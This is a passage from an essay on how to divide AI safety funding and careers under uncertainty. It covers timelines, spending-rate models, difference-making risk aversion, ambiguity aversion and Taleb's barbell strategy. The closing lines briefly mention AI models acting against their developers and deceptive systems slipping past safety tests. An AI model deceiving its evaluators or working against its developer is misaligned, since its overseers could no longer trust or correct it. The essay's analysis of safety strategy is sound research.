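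In the July interview, Ord likewise wanted individuals to specialise while the field as a whole covers every plausible period. He warned against everyone making the same bet.

Delaney also lists reasons that apply to everyone. Someone who starts by preparing for short timelines can switch if AI takes longer to arrive, but nobody can prepare for AI after it has arrived. This favours doing urgent work now and leaving the rest for later. The argument doesn't cover work such as building a movement, which takes many years in sequence and can't be rushed at the end.

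Two of his reasons depend on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. If the overall risk is low, most of it probably comes from unusually short timelines, so efforts to prevent a disaster matter most there. If the risk is very high, short timelines may be nearly hopeless, and effort does more good in longer ones.

Both follow from the common assumption that the probability of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. On such a curve, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance of success, so it is largest when success and failure are equally likely. Two people who agree about timelines can therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about risk. If one thinks the risk is 50 percent on short timelines and 10 percent on long ones, q(1 − q) is 0.25 and 0.09, and a little more effort achieves about 2.8 times as much on short timelines.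 If the other puts the risks at 95 and 60 percent, the values are 0.0475 and 0.24, and the same effort achieves about five times as much on long timelines.

Delaney thinks the reasons to prioritize short timelines are somewhat stronger, and suggests focusing on the "30th percentile", the date by which there is a 30 percent chance that the event has happened. On Greenblatt's odds, that is around early 2029. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic, since in principle people should weigh the effects of their work across all possible dates.

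### How fast to spend the money

A funder can also hedge across timelines by choosing when to spend. Money saved earns interest and can pay for better projects later, but it does nothing if AI arrives first. The fullest attempt to calculate the right speed is from 2022. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and each year spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers. Research and influence build up into a stock of preparedness, S. If artificial general intelligence arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is:

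Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is the S-shaped curve again, with l and S₀ set by how hard the user thinks the problem is. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise the integral of p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) over all future dates, where p(t) represents the user's timelines. The discount rate d, set at 2 percent a year, allows for other catastrophes that might make the work irrelevant.

In the model, doubling a year's research spending produces only about 23 percent more progress that year, so a crash programme at the end wastes money. Waiting also has a drawback, because influence over developers fades and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

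Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3 percent. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best average annual spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 30 percent if the median date was 2030, 12 percent if it was 2040 and 10 percent if it was 2050. For a hard problem, the best rate was about 35 percent with a 2030 median and about 8 percent with a 2040 median.

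They also asked when a funder should act against its own forecast. Saving for long timelines while expecting short ones made sense only occasionally, for example when success was unlikely soon but an achievable amount of preparation would sharply improve the odds. Spending fast with a median forecast of 2050 made sense when research could not replace influence and influence was about to become expensive. They thought betting on short timelines deserved more study because the chance to do so exists only now.

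The results reflect conditions in 2022. The funder in the model starts with about $4 billion, which Cook estimated from the wealth of donors close to effective altruism. More than half of those donors' wealth was Sam Bankman-Fried's, which Forbes put at $17 billion, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. A 2030 median was the short case in 2022, when the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2040. Several well-known forecasters now have medians close to 2030.

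The model also has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It largely ignores safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, which its makers considered the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. They also assumed that spending can't delay the arrival of AI, which rules out much of what governance campaigns try to do. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that in every result the heaviest spending began after the most likely year for AI to arrive, and wondered whether that was a reason to reject the model. This can happen when the funder's money grows faster than the remaining probability shrinks.

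Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used an extended version of the spending model to estimate the value of information about AI timelines. When a funder nearly certain of medium timelines learned that short ones were right and changed its spending to match, the model's measure of success rose by 40 percent. When a funder nearly certain of short timelines learned that medium ones were right and did the same, the measure rose by 20 percent.

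The percentages have different bases, so they don't by themselves justify leaning towards spending early. If the best achievable chance of success were 20 percent on short timelines and 50 percent on medium ones, the first mistake would lower the chance of success by about 6 percentage points and the second by about 8.

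## Whether altruists should want to be sure of making a difference

The funder in Cook and Corlouer's spending model wants to maximize the chance that AI goes well, and doesn't care whether its own grants make the difference. Many people who give money or years of work to a cause do care, and would rather do a modest amount of good for certain than back something that does more good on average but will probably achieve nothing.

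In an earlier example, a funder chose a certain 4-point cut in the risk of catastrophe over an even chance of a 10-point cut, and so left the world in slightly more danger. The preference behind that choice is difference-making risk aversion, which differs from caution about the fate of the world.

### Two kinds of caution

An altruist can be risk averse about how good the world turns out to be, or about how much better they personally make it.

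*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to show that risk aversion about the difference one makes and risk aversion about how the world goes can favour opposite choices. Evie can spend $1,000 on preventing human extinction, which has a minute chance of making an enormous difference, or on a health charity that will very probably do a little good. If she is risk averse about her own difference, she picks the health charity. If she is risk averse about the world, she worries most about the worst outcomes. Extinction may be one of them, so her caution can push her towards trying to prevent it.

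Another character, Mustafa, is choosing between a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria and one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50 percent chance of doing no good in the long run, and that the nets are slightly better on average. Giving everything to the nets leaves a 50 percent chance that his money achieves nothing. Splitting it lowers that chance to 25 percent if the two outcomes are independent. As with the donor who was worried about fraud, splitting reduces little risk other than the risk that Mustafa himself achieves nothing.

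"Difference" here means the change from what would otherwise have happened. In one of the paper's cases, Jacinta sees a drowning child and jumps in quickly to get there before Abdullah, who is better placed to do the rescue. She has caused a rescue but made the child's prospects worse. A safety organisation makes the same mistake if it rushes to start a project because a more capable group is about to start it.

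Most people who talk about making a difference mean something harmless by it. In her talk *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves showed the cover of a book by her co-author MacAskill, whose subtitle includes the words "make a difference". An altruist who maximises the expected difference they make will choose exactly as someone who maximises the expected goodness of the world. Caring about the difference one makes and caring about the goodness of the world lead to different choices when the altruist is risk-averse.

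### The case for wanting to be sure

The most natural defence of wanting to be sure of making a difference is that people want their lives to mean something. A researcher who spends twenty years on an agenda whose assumptions turn out to be false has given up a great deal and changed nothing, whereas someone who spent those years distributing bed nets could point to children who are alive because of it.

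Greaves and colleagues suspect that this desire explains much of the behaviour, and they don't claim that it is wrong in itself. But the people who have it usually think that helping others gives their lives meaning. If they learn that the preference works against the people they want to help, it is hard to see how acting on it makes their lives more meaningful than plain benevolence would. This argument is weaker against someone who wants both to help and to have personally achieved something, and who admits that these are separate aims. That person is entitled to the preference, but shouldn't present it as advice about how to reduce the risk from AI.

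People ordinarily also give moral credit for good that actually happens. If two testers examine two AI models with equal care and only one finds a dangerous flaw, people will thank that one more, though the other did nothing worse. If being the actual cause of a good outcome has moral worth of its own, it makes sense to want to be sure of causing some good. This view is controversial, and many consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reject it. Even those who accept it have to decide how much extra risk of catastrophe they would tolerate to be surer of making a difference.

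A related defence appeals to the value of improvement. Suppose two countries have the same total happiness over a century, but one climbs from misery to comfort while the other falls from comfort to misery. Many people think the first has the better history. If improvement matters in itself, altruists have a reason to consider changes as well as final states. But that is a reason to welcome improvements from any source, and it doesn't show why altruists should want to be certain of causing one themselves.

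Wanting to be sure of making a difference also looks less selfish when a community wants it. If the whole safety field put all its resources into one danger that never materialised, people could reasonably call that a tragic waste, without anyone's vanity being involved. The community's concern also leads to a different policy from the individual's, because the field can be fairly sure that its combined work will make a difference while each member takes a long shot.

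A risk-neutral person can also have practical reasons to play safe. Suppose a researcher on a speculative agenda would do 10 units of good a year on average, but would probably see no results and quit after five years. In a safer job they would do 4 units a year for thirty years, for a total of 120 units instead of 50. Here caution is a way to do more good, and someone who wouldn't get discouraged wouldn't need it.

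The strongest motive for wanting to be sure of making a difference may be a suspicion of tiny probabilities. In expected-value reasoning, a large enough payoff can outweigh any odds. Philosophers illustrate the problem with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. If you think there is any chance that the stranger is honest, a big enough promise makes handing over the wallet the better bet. Similarly, Evie's chance of preventing extinction might be one in a trillion trillion. If success would save ten thousand trillion trillion future lives, her gift saves 10,000 lives on average, though it will almost certainly save none. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference can decline such bets.

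This motive has less to do with AI safety than it seems. The tiny number in Evie's case is the chance that her own gift decides the outcome, though the catastrophe itself may be quite likely. Suppose each of 1,000 donors could lower the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it and might reasonably feel that this is negligible. But if they all decline for that reason, the risk stays a full percentage point higher than if they had all given.

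People who consistently want to be sure of making a difference also have little reason to hold a safety portfolio. A donor who spreads money over ten independent agendas, each with a 5 percent chance of mattering, still has about a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing (0.95¹⁰). Bed nets are much more likely to make a difference. Rethink Priorities' series on alternatives to maximising expected value, which includes *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, found that caution about the difference one makes can lead to very different choices from either expected value or caution about how the world turns out. Caution about the difference one makes tends to favour global health over preventing extinction, and people over animals that may not be sentient.

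### Refusing a better lottery

Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting to be sure of making a difference can lead an altruist to reject an option that is plainly better for the world. Suppose the world will be worth 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the altruist can choose between two acts. Act A adds 5 in either case. Act B adds 16 if the world would otherwise be worth 0, and subtracts 4 if it would otherwise be worth 10.

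| | World would be bad | World would be good |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Act A | 5 | 15 |
| Act B | 16 | 6 |

Act A gives an even chance of a world with goodness 5 or 15, and act B gives an even chance of 6 or 16. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some levels. For example, B is certain to reach at least 6, while A has only a 50 percent chance. Someone who cares only about how good the world is, and doesn't mind which state of the world leads to which outcome, should choose B.

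A difference-averse donor looks instead at the difference each option makes, which is +5 for certain for A and either +16 or −4 for B. If the donor counts each unit of harm as twice as important as a unit of good, B is worth (16 − 8)/2 = 4 and A is worth 5, so the donor picks A. Any donor who counts harm as more than 1.5 times as important as good also picks A.

In the paper's version, the outcome depends on a coin flip. If the agent does nothing, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One act raises these to 20 and 10. The other leaves the world at 10 on heads and raises it to a little over 20 on tails. Suppose the agent's satisfaction is the square root of the difference they make, so each further unit adds less. They then prefer the first act even when the second would raise the world to 39 on tails, because the first gives a certain satisfaction of √10, about 3.16, while the second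 gives an expected satisfaction of half of √39, about 3.12. The agent therefore chooses even odds of a world worth 10 or 20 over even odds of one worth 10 or 39.

Act B resembles some real proposals in AI governance, such as a slowdown. A slowdown would do a great deal of good if AI would otherwise end in disaster, but some harm if AI would have been safe, because people would wait longer for its benefits. Act A resembles a modest programme that helps a little in either case. A difference-averse funder leans towards the modest programme because the slowdown might make things worse.

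In the example, B strictly dominates A only if the good state is between 9 and 11 units better than the bad one. If the gap is 20, B brings the world to 16 either way, while A leaves it at 5 or 25. B no longer dominates, since A has the higher best case, but B has the higher average and the better worst case, so a risk-neutral person and someone cautious about how the world turns out would both still choose it. If there is no gap, B could leave the world worse off than it would have been, and caution about either the state of the world or the difference one makes may favour A. The difference-averse donor treats all these cases the same, because they don't consider the size of the gap.

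Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes stochastic dominance more common. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that with enough of this uncertainty, choosing by stochastic dominance recovers most of the plausible advice of expected-value reasoning. For example, one act might add 1 for certain while another has an even chance of adding 3 or nothing. If everything else is fixed, neither dominates. But if the value of everything else is an unknown whole number, independent of the gamble's outcome, dominance depends on how likely the total is to reach each level t under each act.

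The sure act reaches t whenever the rest of the world is worth at least t − 1. The gamble does better than the sure act if it pays and the rest is worth exactly t − 3 or t − 2. It does worse if it fails and the rest is worth exactly t − 1. Since paying and failing are equally likely, the gamble has at least as good a chance at every level provided that:

P(t − 1) ≤ P(t − 2) + P(t − 3)

for every t, where P gives the probability of each value of the rest of the world. This holds when very bad values become less likely only gradually, by a factor of no more than about 1.6 for each unit. A donor whose gift is tiny compared with their uncertainty about the world therefore has a reason to take the better gamble without ever assuming that expected value is what counts. The argument needs the gamble's success to be independent of how the rest of the world goes, and safety work often pays off only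 if the world is in danger. When it does, it raises the worst outcomes, which should appeal even more to a person who is cautious about the world.

### When everyone plays safe

Greaves and colleagues' second argument is that a group can do less good when each member wants to be fairly sure of making a difference. In their example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives for certain but also does a small harm, worth, say, half a life. A risky one saves four lives or none, and if both men choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Because both want to be fairly sure of their own contribution, they choose safe projects and together do three lives' worth of good. If both had chosen risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain.

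Groups of altruists can do badly for other reasons, just as two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each has guessed wrongly about the other. To set such cases aside, Greaves and colleagues assume that everyone has the same beliefs about the world. They then ask whether there is any stable arrangement that doesn't leave the world worse off for certain than some other arrangement would. An arrangement is stable if nobody wants to change their choice given what the others are doing. People who all maximise the same expected value always have such an arrangement, because none of them can raise that value by departing from the joint plan that maximises it. Rio and Renzo have no such arrangement. Greaves and colleagues conclude that difference-making risk aversion can't be pure benevolence, though they admit that the argument isn't watertight.

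Imagine 1,000 donors who can each do 1 unit of good for certain or take a 60 percent chance of doing 2. If each donor's satisfaction is the square root of the good they do, the sure option gives them 1 and the gamble gives them 0.6 × 1.41 = 0.85 on average, so they all play safe and do 1,000 units of good in total. If they all gamble instead, and the gambles are independent, the total averages 1,200 with a standard deviation of 31. The chance that the group does less good than it would by playing safe is less than one in a billion.

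But if a single coin decides all the gambles, the group does 2,000 units of good 60 percent of the time and nothing 40 percent of the time. The average is still 1,200, but the standard deviation is now 980. A group cautious about its total might reasonably prefer the sure 1,000. Even small correlations matter a lot at this scale. If every pair of gambles had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 311, ten times the figure for independent gambles.

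AI safety is some way towards the single coin, since many agendas rest on the same assumptions about future systems. Whether that makes the sure option right depends on what the total is for. If preventing a catastrophe takes a certain amount of good work, the chance of success is:

| What the donors do | 900 units needed | 1,100 units needed |
|---|---|---|
| All take the sure option | 100% | 0% |
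| All gamble, independently | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| All gamble on one coin | 60% | 60% |

Altruists do better with the sure option than with a gamble only if their gambles are correlated and their sure contributions are together enough to solve the problem. That corresponds to the optimistic scenario in Anthropic's 2023 post, in which existing methods are nearly sufficient. If the problem is harder than that, a thousand small, sure contributions will certainly fall short, and gambling is better even if every gamble depends on the same coin flip.

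When everyone has backed the same gamble, donors who care about the total can also look for gambles that pay off when that one fails. Each of these may be as risky for the individual donor as the popular gamble, so a difference-averse donor won't take it. A field full of such donors will find it hard to correct its own concentration.

This harm is greater for careers than for money, because careers are much harder to split. Suppose exactly one of four agendas is right, and each is equally likely. Four researchers can each do 1 unit of good in a safe job, or 6 if they work on the right agenda. If each takes a different agenda, the group is certain to do 6 units, but each researcher has a 75 percent chance of doing nothing, so all of them may choose the safe job and do 4 units in total. Four donors in the same position can each split their money equally among the agendas. If the good a grant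 does is proportional to its size, each donor is then certain to do 1.5 units, so their caution doesn't reduce the total good done.

Rio and Renzo could also avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make as a pair. But it is unclear why they should stop at the pair, since they belong to a larger community, which is itself part of the world. Widening the group until it includes everyone turns the preference into ordinary caution about the state of the world. The choice of time period raises the same difficulty. A donor who took the 60 percent gamble every year for forty years would do about 48 units of good on average, with only about a 7 percent chance of ending below the 40 units that playing safe would guarantee. The gambles therefore look sensible over a lifetime but not one year at a time. The choice of unit matters less for Coefficient Giving, because its grants make up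 so much of the field's spending.

Altruists who care only about the world can get into a similar trap if some are more cautious than others. In another of the paper's cases, Hong is cautious about the total number of lives saved and Liu is risk-neutral. If both do A, they save 50 or 150 lives, depending on a coin flip. If both do B, they save slightly fewer either way. Yet Hong prefers B whatever Liu does, because it narrows the range of outcomes, and Liu prefers B whatever Hong does, because it raises the average. They therefore both do B and save fewer lives. A cautious foundation and a bold one that keep adjusting to each other could end up in the same position, and they would gain from first agreeing how much risk the field should take.

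### Buchak's case for splitting

Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, defends risk aversion about the total amount of good. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) uses a theory in which a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probability. The value of a gamble is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. An expected-value maximiser uses the chance itself, while a risk-avoidant person might use its square, so that an improvement with a 50 percent chance counts for only a quarter of its value.

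Suppose a donor has $200 for two charities. Every $100 does 1 unit of good at a charity that works poorly and 2 units at one that works well, and each charity has an even chance of working well. However the donor divides the money, it does 3 units of good on average. With squared probabilities, the values are:

| How the two charities' success is related | All to one | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Both work well or neither does | 2.5 | 2.5 |
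| Independent | 2.5 | 2.63 |
| Exactly one works well | 2.5 | 3 |

The gain from splitting rises as the charities become less likely to succeed together, much as it does for Markowitz's investor. This gain can also justify giving up some expected value. If the charities are independent, this donor will still split when the second charity has only a 37 percent chance of working well.

These results assume that nothing else in the world is uncertain. Buchak describes three situations in which, without that assumption, a risk-avoidant donor shouldn't split. If one charity protects against a danger the world already faces, the donor should give it everything, as insurance. If the world is uncertain enough for Tarsney's result to apply, the charity with the higher expected value stochastically dominates the split. And if other people have already given at least $200 more to one charity than to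 the other, the donor should give everything to the neglected one, which hedges everyone's combined bet. This last rule matches Cotton-Barratt's advice to look for gaps in the community's portfolio, though Buchak reaches it from risk aversion. Small safety donors are often in one of these situations, so her theory gives them much less reason to split than her simple case suggests.

Caution about the world also doesn't favour the sure thing. Buchak compares three programmes that add the same expected value. A "steady increase" makes ordinary life a little better. "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of a terrible event, and an "existential lottery ticket" raises the chance of a wonderful one. To put numbers on it, let the terrible event be worth −100, the wonderful one +100 and ordinary life 0, with chances of 10, 10 and 80 percent. Each programme adds 1 unit on average:

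| Programme | What it changes | Gain with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Chance of the terrible event falls to 9% | 1.81 |
| Steady increase | Ordinary life rises to 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | Chance of the wonderful event rises to 11% | 0.21 |

A risk-averse person prefers work that insures against the worst outcomes, and a risk-seeking person prefers work with a small chance of a very good one, so neither has a reason to choose the programme that is most certain to help. Most AI safety work is insurance, so a donor who leaves it for something more certain can't justify the move by being cautious about the world. How programmes rank does depend on which outcome is worst. Someone who thinks AI could lock in lasting misery, worse than extinction, should focus on preventing that, and survival alone would not count as success.

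Buchak leaves open whether people should think of giving as something each does alone or as a joint enterprise. In a joint enterprise, the sums are large enough to change the overall outcome, and the case for diversifying is stronger. She also leaves open whether the attitude to risk that counts should be the giver's, the recipients' or an objectively correct one. In a conference talk in July 2026, Buchak (2026) linked taking risks on another person's behalf to sharing benefits and burdens fairly among people, including when nobody knows the other person's attitude to risk. These attitudes are usually unknown in AI safety, where the people who bear the risk include everyone alive and perhaps everyone who might live later.

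### When nobody knows the odds

People can also dislike not knowing the odds, which is different from disliking risk. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, and this preference is called ambiguity aversion. In a common model of it, the person works out the expected value under each set of probabilities they find credible and gives extra weight to the lowest.

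Safety work is full of ambiguity, so donors who dislike ambiguity about how much difference they make will tend to avoid funding it. These donors won't violate stochastic dominance, on reasonable ways of extending that rule to unknown odds, but Greaves and colleagues show that a group of them can still defeat its own aims.

In their example, Bussaba wins her bet if a black ball is drawn, and Rochana wins hers if a red one is. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and one on the unknown urn saves 10.5. Both women think the chance of black in the unknown urn is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. If each gives more than about 62 percent of the weight to the lowest estimate of her own chance of winning, both prefer the known urn, and together they save exactly 10 lives. If both had bet on the unknown urn, one of them would still have won, and they would have saved 10.5.

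The two kinds of caution also lead to different choices here. Suppose experts' estimates of the risk from AI run from 5 to 40 percent. One programme would halve the risk, and another would cut it by exactly 4 points. Halving would cut the risk by anywhere from 2.5 to 20 points, so a very pessimistic donor who cares about the difference they make will choose the certain 4. An equally pessimistic donor who cares about how much risk remains should choose halving, because it leaves the risk at no more than 20 percent, while the other programme could leave it as high as 36. Halving also makes the future less ambiguous, because it narrows the range of credible estimates from 35 points to 17.5.

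In a similar case from the paper, Catalina can build ties with either of two parties before an election whose result nobody can predict. Her influence afterwards will depend on how close she is to the winner. She will court both parties if she dislikes ambiguity about her own influence, but if she dislikes ambiguity about how well the country does, she should court whichever party would govern worse without her. An AI policy group that divides its time evenly between parties to keep its access safe should ask whether it is reducing ambiguity about its own influence or about how well the country does.

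According to Buchak, splitting reduces ambiguity only when the unknown probabilities constrain each other. Suppose one agenda works only if future AI systems resemble present ones, and another only if they don't. A funder may not know whether the chance of resemblance is 25 or 75 percent, but knows that the two agendas' chances add up to 100 percent. Dividing the money then removes the ambiguity about how much good it will do. If the two agendas depend on unrelated unknowns, both chances could be low, and splitting leaves the funder as exposed as before. A funder who wants to hedge against ignorance should therefore look for agendas that rest on opposite answers to the same question.

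### Repairing the preference

Michael St Jules, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, has some sympathy for difference-making risk aversion but rejects the standard version. In *Better difference-making views* (2024), he objects that it gives special status to one option, usually doing nothing, and measures all the others against it. He argues that people who judge acts only by their consequences have no reason to treat inaction this way. He grants that a habit of avoiding harm may work well in practice, since some altruists have underrated the damage done by breaking rules, such as those against fraud, but he doesn't think this shows the standard version is morally right.

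The baseline also causes problems with side effects. Any action has unpredictable consequences, and may even cause or prevent a distant tornado. Suppose a grant does 5 units of good, but its remote side effects are equally likely to add 20 units or subtract 20. These side effects average zero, and doing nothing would have had side effects too. Yet a donor who counts harm double values the grant at (25 − 30)/2 = −2.5 and doesn't make it. St Jules worries that, followed consistently, the preference favours doing nothing in almost every case. It would certainly cause problems for AI safety, where a technique that makes models more reliable may also speed up their development.

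His remaining objection is that the preference discourages changes of plan. Imagine a foundation whose current project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 6 units of harm, an average of +2. An adviser knows of another project that would do 3 units of good for certain. Switching is safer and better on average. But compared with what the foundation would otherwise have done, advising a switch makes a difference of −7 or +9. If the adviser counts harm double, that averages −2.5, so the adviser says nothing. If the foundation had the same preferences and compared each project with doing nothing, it would have wanted to switch.

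St Jules proposes several repairs. One is to evaluate the act relative to the baseline, then the baseline relative to the act, and subtract the second result from the first. For a donor who counts harm double, this solves the problems by cancelling the extra weight on harm, which also removes the risk aversion and leaves plain expected value.

Other repairs change the baseline. The donor could compare each option with one picked at random, with the best or worst option available, or with every other option in turn. Under these rules, whether one option beats another can depend on whether a third is available, which many decision theorists consider irrational. St Jules accepts this if there is a good reason for it. He also noted in 2026 that if the random choice covered every tiny action a person might take, the baseline would again amount to doing nothing.

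If every option serves as a baseline, a preference for being sure of making a difference can favour long shots even more than expected value does, even though people may adopt it to avoid long shots. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a one in a million chance of saving a million. Measured against the long shot, the sure option has a one in a million chance of saving 999,999 fewer lives, and a rule that penalises large losses severely will count that heavily against the sure option.

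Another repair uses an S-shaped function, such as the arctangent, to shrink the weight of very large gains and losses. This stops remote side effects from paralysing the donor and keeps tiny chances of vast payoffs from dominating the decision, but the donor can still refuse better lotteries. In the example of acts A and B, A scores arctan 5, about 1.37, and B scores the average of arctan 16 and −arctan 4, about 0.09, so the donor still picks A.

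To fix that, St Jules suggests sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 5 and 15, and B gives 6 and 16. A is therefore better than doing nothing by 5 in both the worse and the better outcome, and B by 6, so the donor chooses B. Combining sorting with the S-shaped function could give sensible answers both here and in Evie's case, if Evie treats the rest of the world as fixed. But sorting requires an estimate of how good the whole world would be without the donor, including the lives of people the donor will never affect. Leaving those people out would restore the focus on the donor's own contribution, and the donor could again choose a worse lottery for the world.

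## Taleb's barbell applied to AI safety

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events, recommends a barbell strategy, named after the weightlifting bar with a weight at each end. A person puts most of their resources in the safest position available, a small part in very speculative ones, and nothing in the moderate options that people who dislike risk often choose.

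### Why Taleb avoids the middle

In *Antifragile* (2012), as quoted by the investment blog Value Investing World (2013), Taleb describes combining extreme caution in some areas with many small risks in others. The newsletter Squishy Computer gives a common split of 90 percent in Treasury bills, cash and short-term bonds, and 10 percent in options, start-ups and volatile shares. If the safe part holds its value, the investor can lose at most 10 percent of the portfolio. If the risky part grows twentyfold, the whole portfolio nearly triples.

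Investors are most likely to misjudge the risk of medium-risk investments. Suppose a fund seems to have a 2 percent chance of losing half its value, but the real chance is 10 percent. Someone who put all their savings in the fund is five times as likely to lose half their savings as they thought. An investor with a barbell may misjudge the speculative tenth just as badly, but can lose no more than that tenth.

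The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management showed how much a mistake about moderate risk can cost. Its models rated its positions as low-risk, so it borrowed heavily to magnify their small returns. It collapsed in 1998 when markets moved further than the models had allowed for.

### Deriving the barbell from a limit on losses

Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, derive the barbell from two observations about real investors. Investors face limits from clients and regulators on how much they may lose, and they know very little else about their returns. Geman and colleagues consider the correlations that Markowitz's method needs too unstable to measure precisely. They also object to variance as a measure of risk because reducing it removes unexpected gains as well as unexpected losses.

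The derivation starts with three numbers: a threshold loss, the chance of losing more than that, and the average loss when this happens. If returns follow a bell curve, these numbers determine the whole distribution. With a threshold of 10 percent and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, an average loss of 13 percent in the bad cases implies an expected return of 1.8 percent and a standard deviation of 7.2 percent. With an average loss of 12 percent, the expected return is −2.1 percent. An investor with this threshold and probability can expect a profit only by accepting an average loss of more than about 12.5 percent in the bad cases.

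Geman and colleagues then drop the bell curve. They keep the limits on losses, fix the average return, and otherwise choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is a measure of unpredictability. This avoids assuming anything the investor doesn't know. In the simplest case, the investor can rule out any loss below a floor K. If μ is the expected return, the probability density of a return x above the floor is:

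f(x) = e^(−(x − K)/(μ − K)) / (μ − K)

With a floor of −10 percent and an expected return of 5 percent, the result compares with a bell curve as follows.

| | Floor at −10% | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of losing more than 10% | 0% | 16% |
| The best 5% of outcomes start at | 35% | 30% |

Markowitz's investor is indifferent between the two columns because they have the same mean and variance. The first is a barbell: its worst case is known, and the outcomes above it are as uncertain as possible. An investor can limit losses without a model of returns, since someone who keeps 80 percent of a portfolio in cash cannot lose more than 20 percent.

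Taleb included the derivation in his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). The derivation assumes the average return, so it doesn't show that a barbell earns more than a moderate portfolio. Without that assumption there is no solution, because the gains could be spread over an ever wider range. A safety funder would have to supply both the floor and the average return, and neither is easy to find.

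### Convexity

The speculative end of the barbell relies on convexity. A payoff is convex when a good surprise adds more than an equally large bad surprise takes away, so greater uncertainty raises the average payoff. Taleb (2012), in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, credits convex payoffs, rather than luck or planning, with driving scientific discovery. Moontower Meta's *Taleb Lessons* explains that researchers who experiment know in advance how much they can lose, and can keep what works and discard the rest.

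Suppose a pilot costs 1 unit and reveals how much the finished project would be worth, and finishing it costs another 10. The funder finishes only projects worth more than 10. Three projects with the same average value then give very different results.

| Value of the finished project | Average value | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 10 | −1 |
| 0 or 20, equally likely | 10 | 4 |
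| 100 with a 10% chance, otherwise 0 | 10 | 8 |

The most uncertain project is the best only because the funder can drop it after a bad pilot. If the pilot gave no information, all three projects would have an average gain of −1. Safety research often resembles that case because success can be hard to recognise.

In the part of his essay reproduced in Farnam Street's *Seven Rules of Anti-Fragility*, Taleb also warns that trial and error doesn't always help, since errors cause planes to crash and buildings to collapse. A bet is convex only if its failures do little harm.

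### What a safety barbell would contain

A safety funder might fill the safe end of the barbell with work that helps under most assumptions about future AI, such as securing models against theft, testing them for dangerous behaviour, and reporting incidents so that other developers can learn from them. The other end would hold new AI designs that are safer from the start, and theoretical work on what it means for an AI system to be safe. A strict barbell would leave out agendas with a moderate chance of success, such as scalable oversight.

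Few people have proposed a barbell strategy for AI safety. The 2022 post that urged the field to diversify comes closest, with a line recommending a few big bets and many small ones when uncertainty is high. But its big bets are not safe positions, so the strategy differs from Taleb's.

Other works describe something like a barbell, or only one end of it. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026), an online essay, calls for a portfolio of two kinds of strategy. Some help in many possible futures, such as transparency rules for AI companies, and others would be vital in some futures and useless in others, such as methods for verifying a treaty to pause AI. The essay doesn't tell readers to avoid the middle or say how to divide the effort. *Radical Optionality* makes a proposal that would suit the safe end. Governments would build strong regulators with flexible powers and good access to information, so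 that they could respond to many scenarios without burdening companies much now. *Let's Fund Weird AI Safety Projects* argues for unusual approaches, especially ones that take economics and politics seriously.

Taleb's ideas have reached AI safety mainly through work on testing. *Position* (2025), a conference paper, calls for AI systems that improve under stress and for continual stress tests in place of fixed ones, which can miss rare events. This advice is about AI systems and offers little guidance on dividing a budget. The blog post *Black Swans and AI* recommends the barbell for building systems that can adapt to shocks. Applying the barbell to the division of safety effort is therefore largely an extrapolation from finance, and each step of it needs testing.

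### No safety work is a riskless asset

Even in finance, critics object that no asset is completely safe. Treasury bonds are safe if the owner measures wealth in dollars, but they are little help if a hurricane hits, the dollar collapses, or the government seizes the owner's assets. A reasonable reply is that investors can use the safest asset available and adjust the size of their risky bets to account for its remaining risk.

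This reply doesn't work as well for AI safety. An investor can avoid stock market risk by holding only cash, but everyone is exposed to the risk from AI whether or not they fund safety work. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and a funder who spent everything on security and testing could cut it to 17. Even if that reduction were certain, the world would still face a 17 percent risk. Putting 80 percent of the budget into testing limits how much money can be lost on long shots, but it doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be.

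Baseline work also protects against only some failure modes. Good security stops people from stealing a model, but it doesn't help if the model acts against its own developer. Tests can miss deceptive systems, and incident reports come after the harm.

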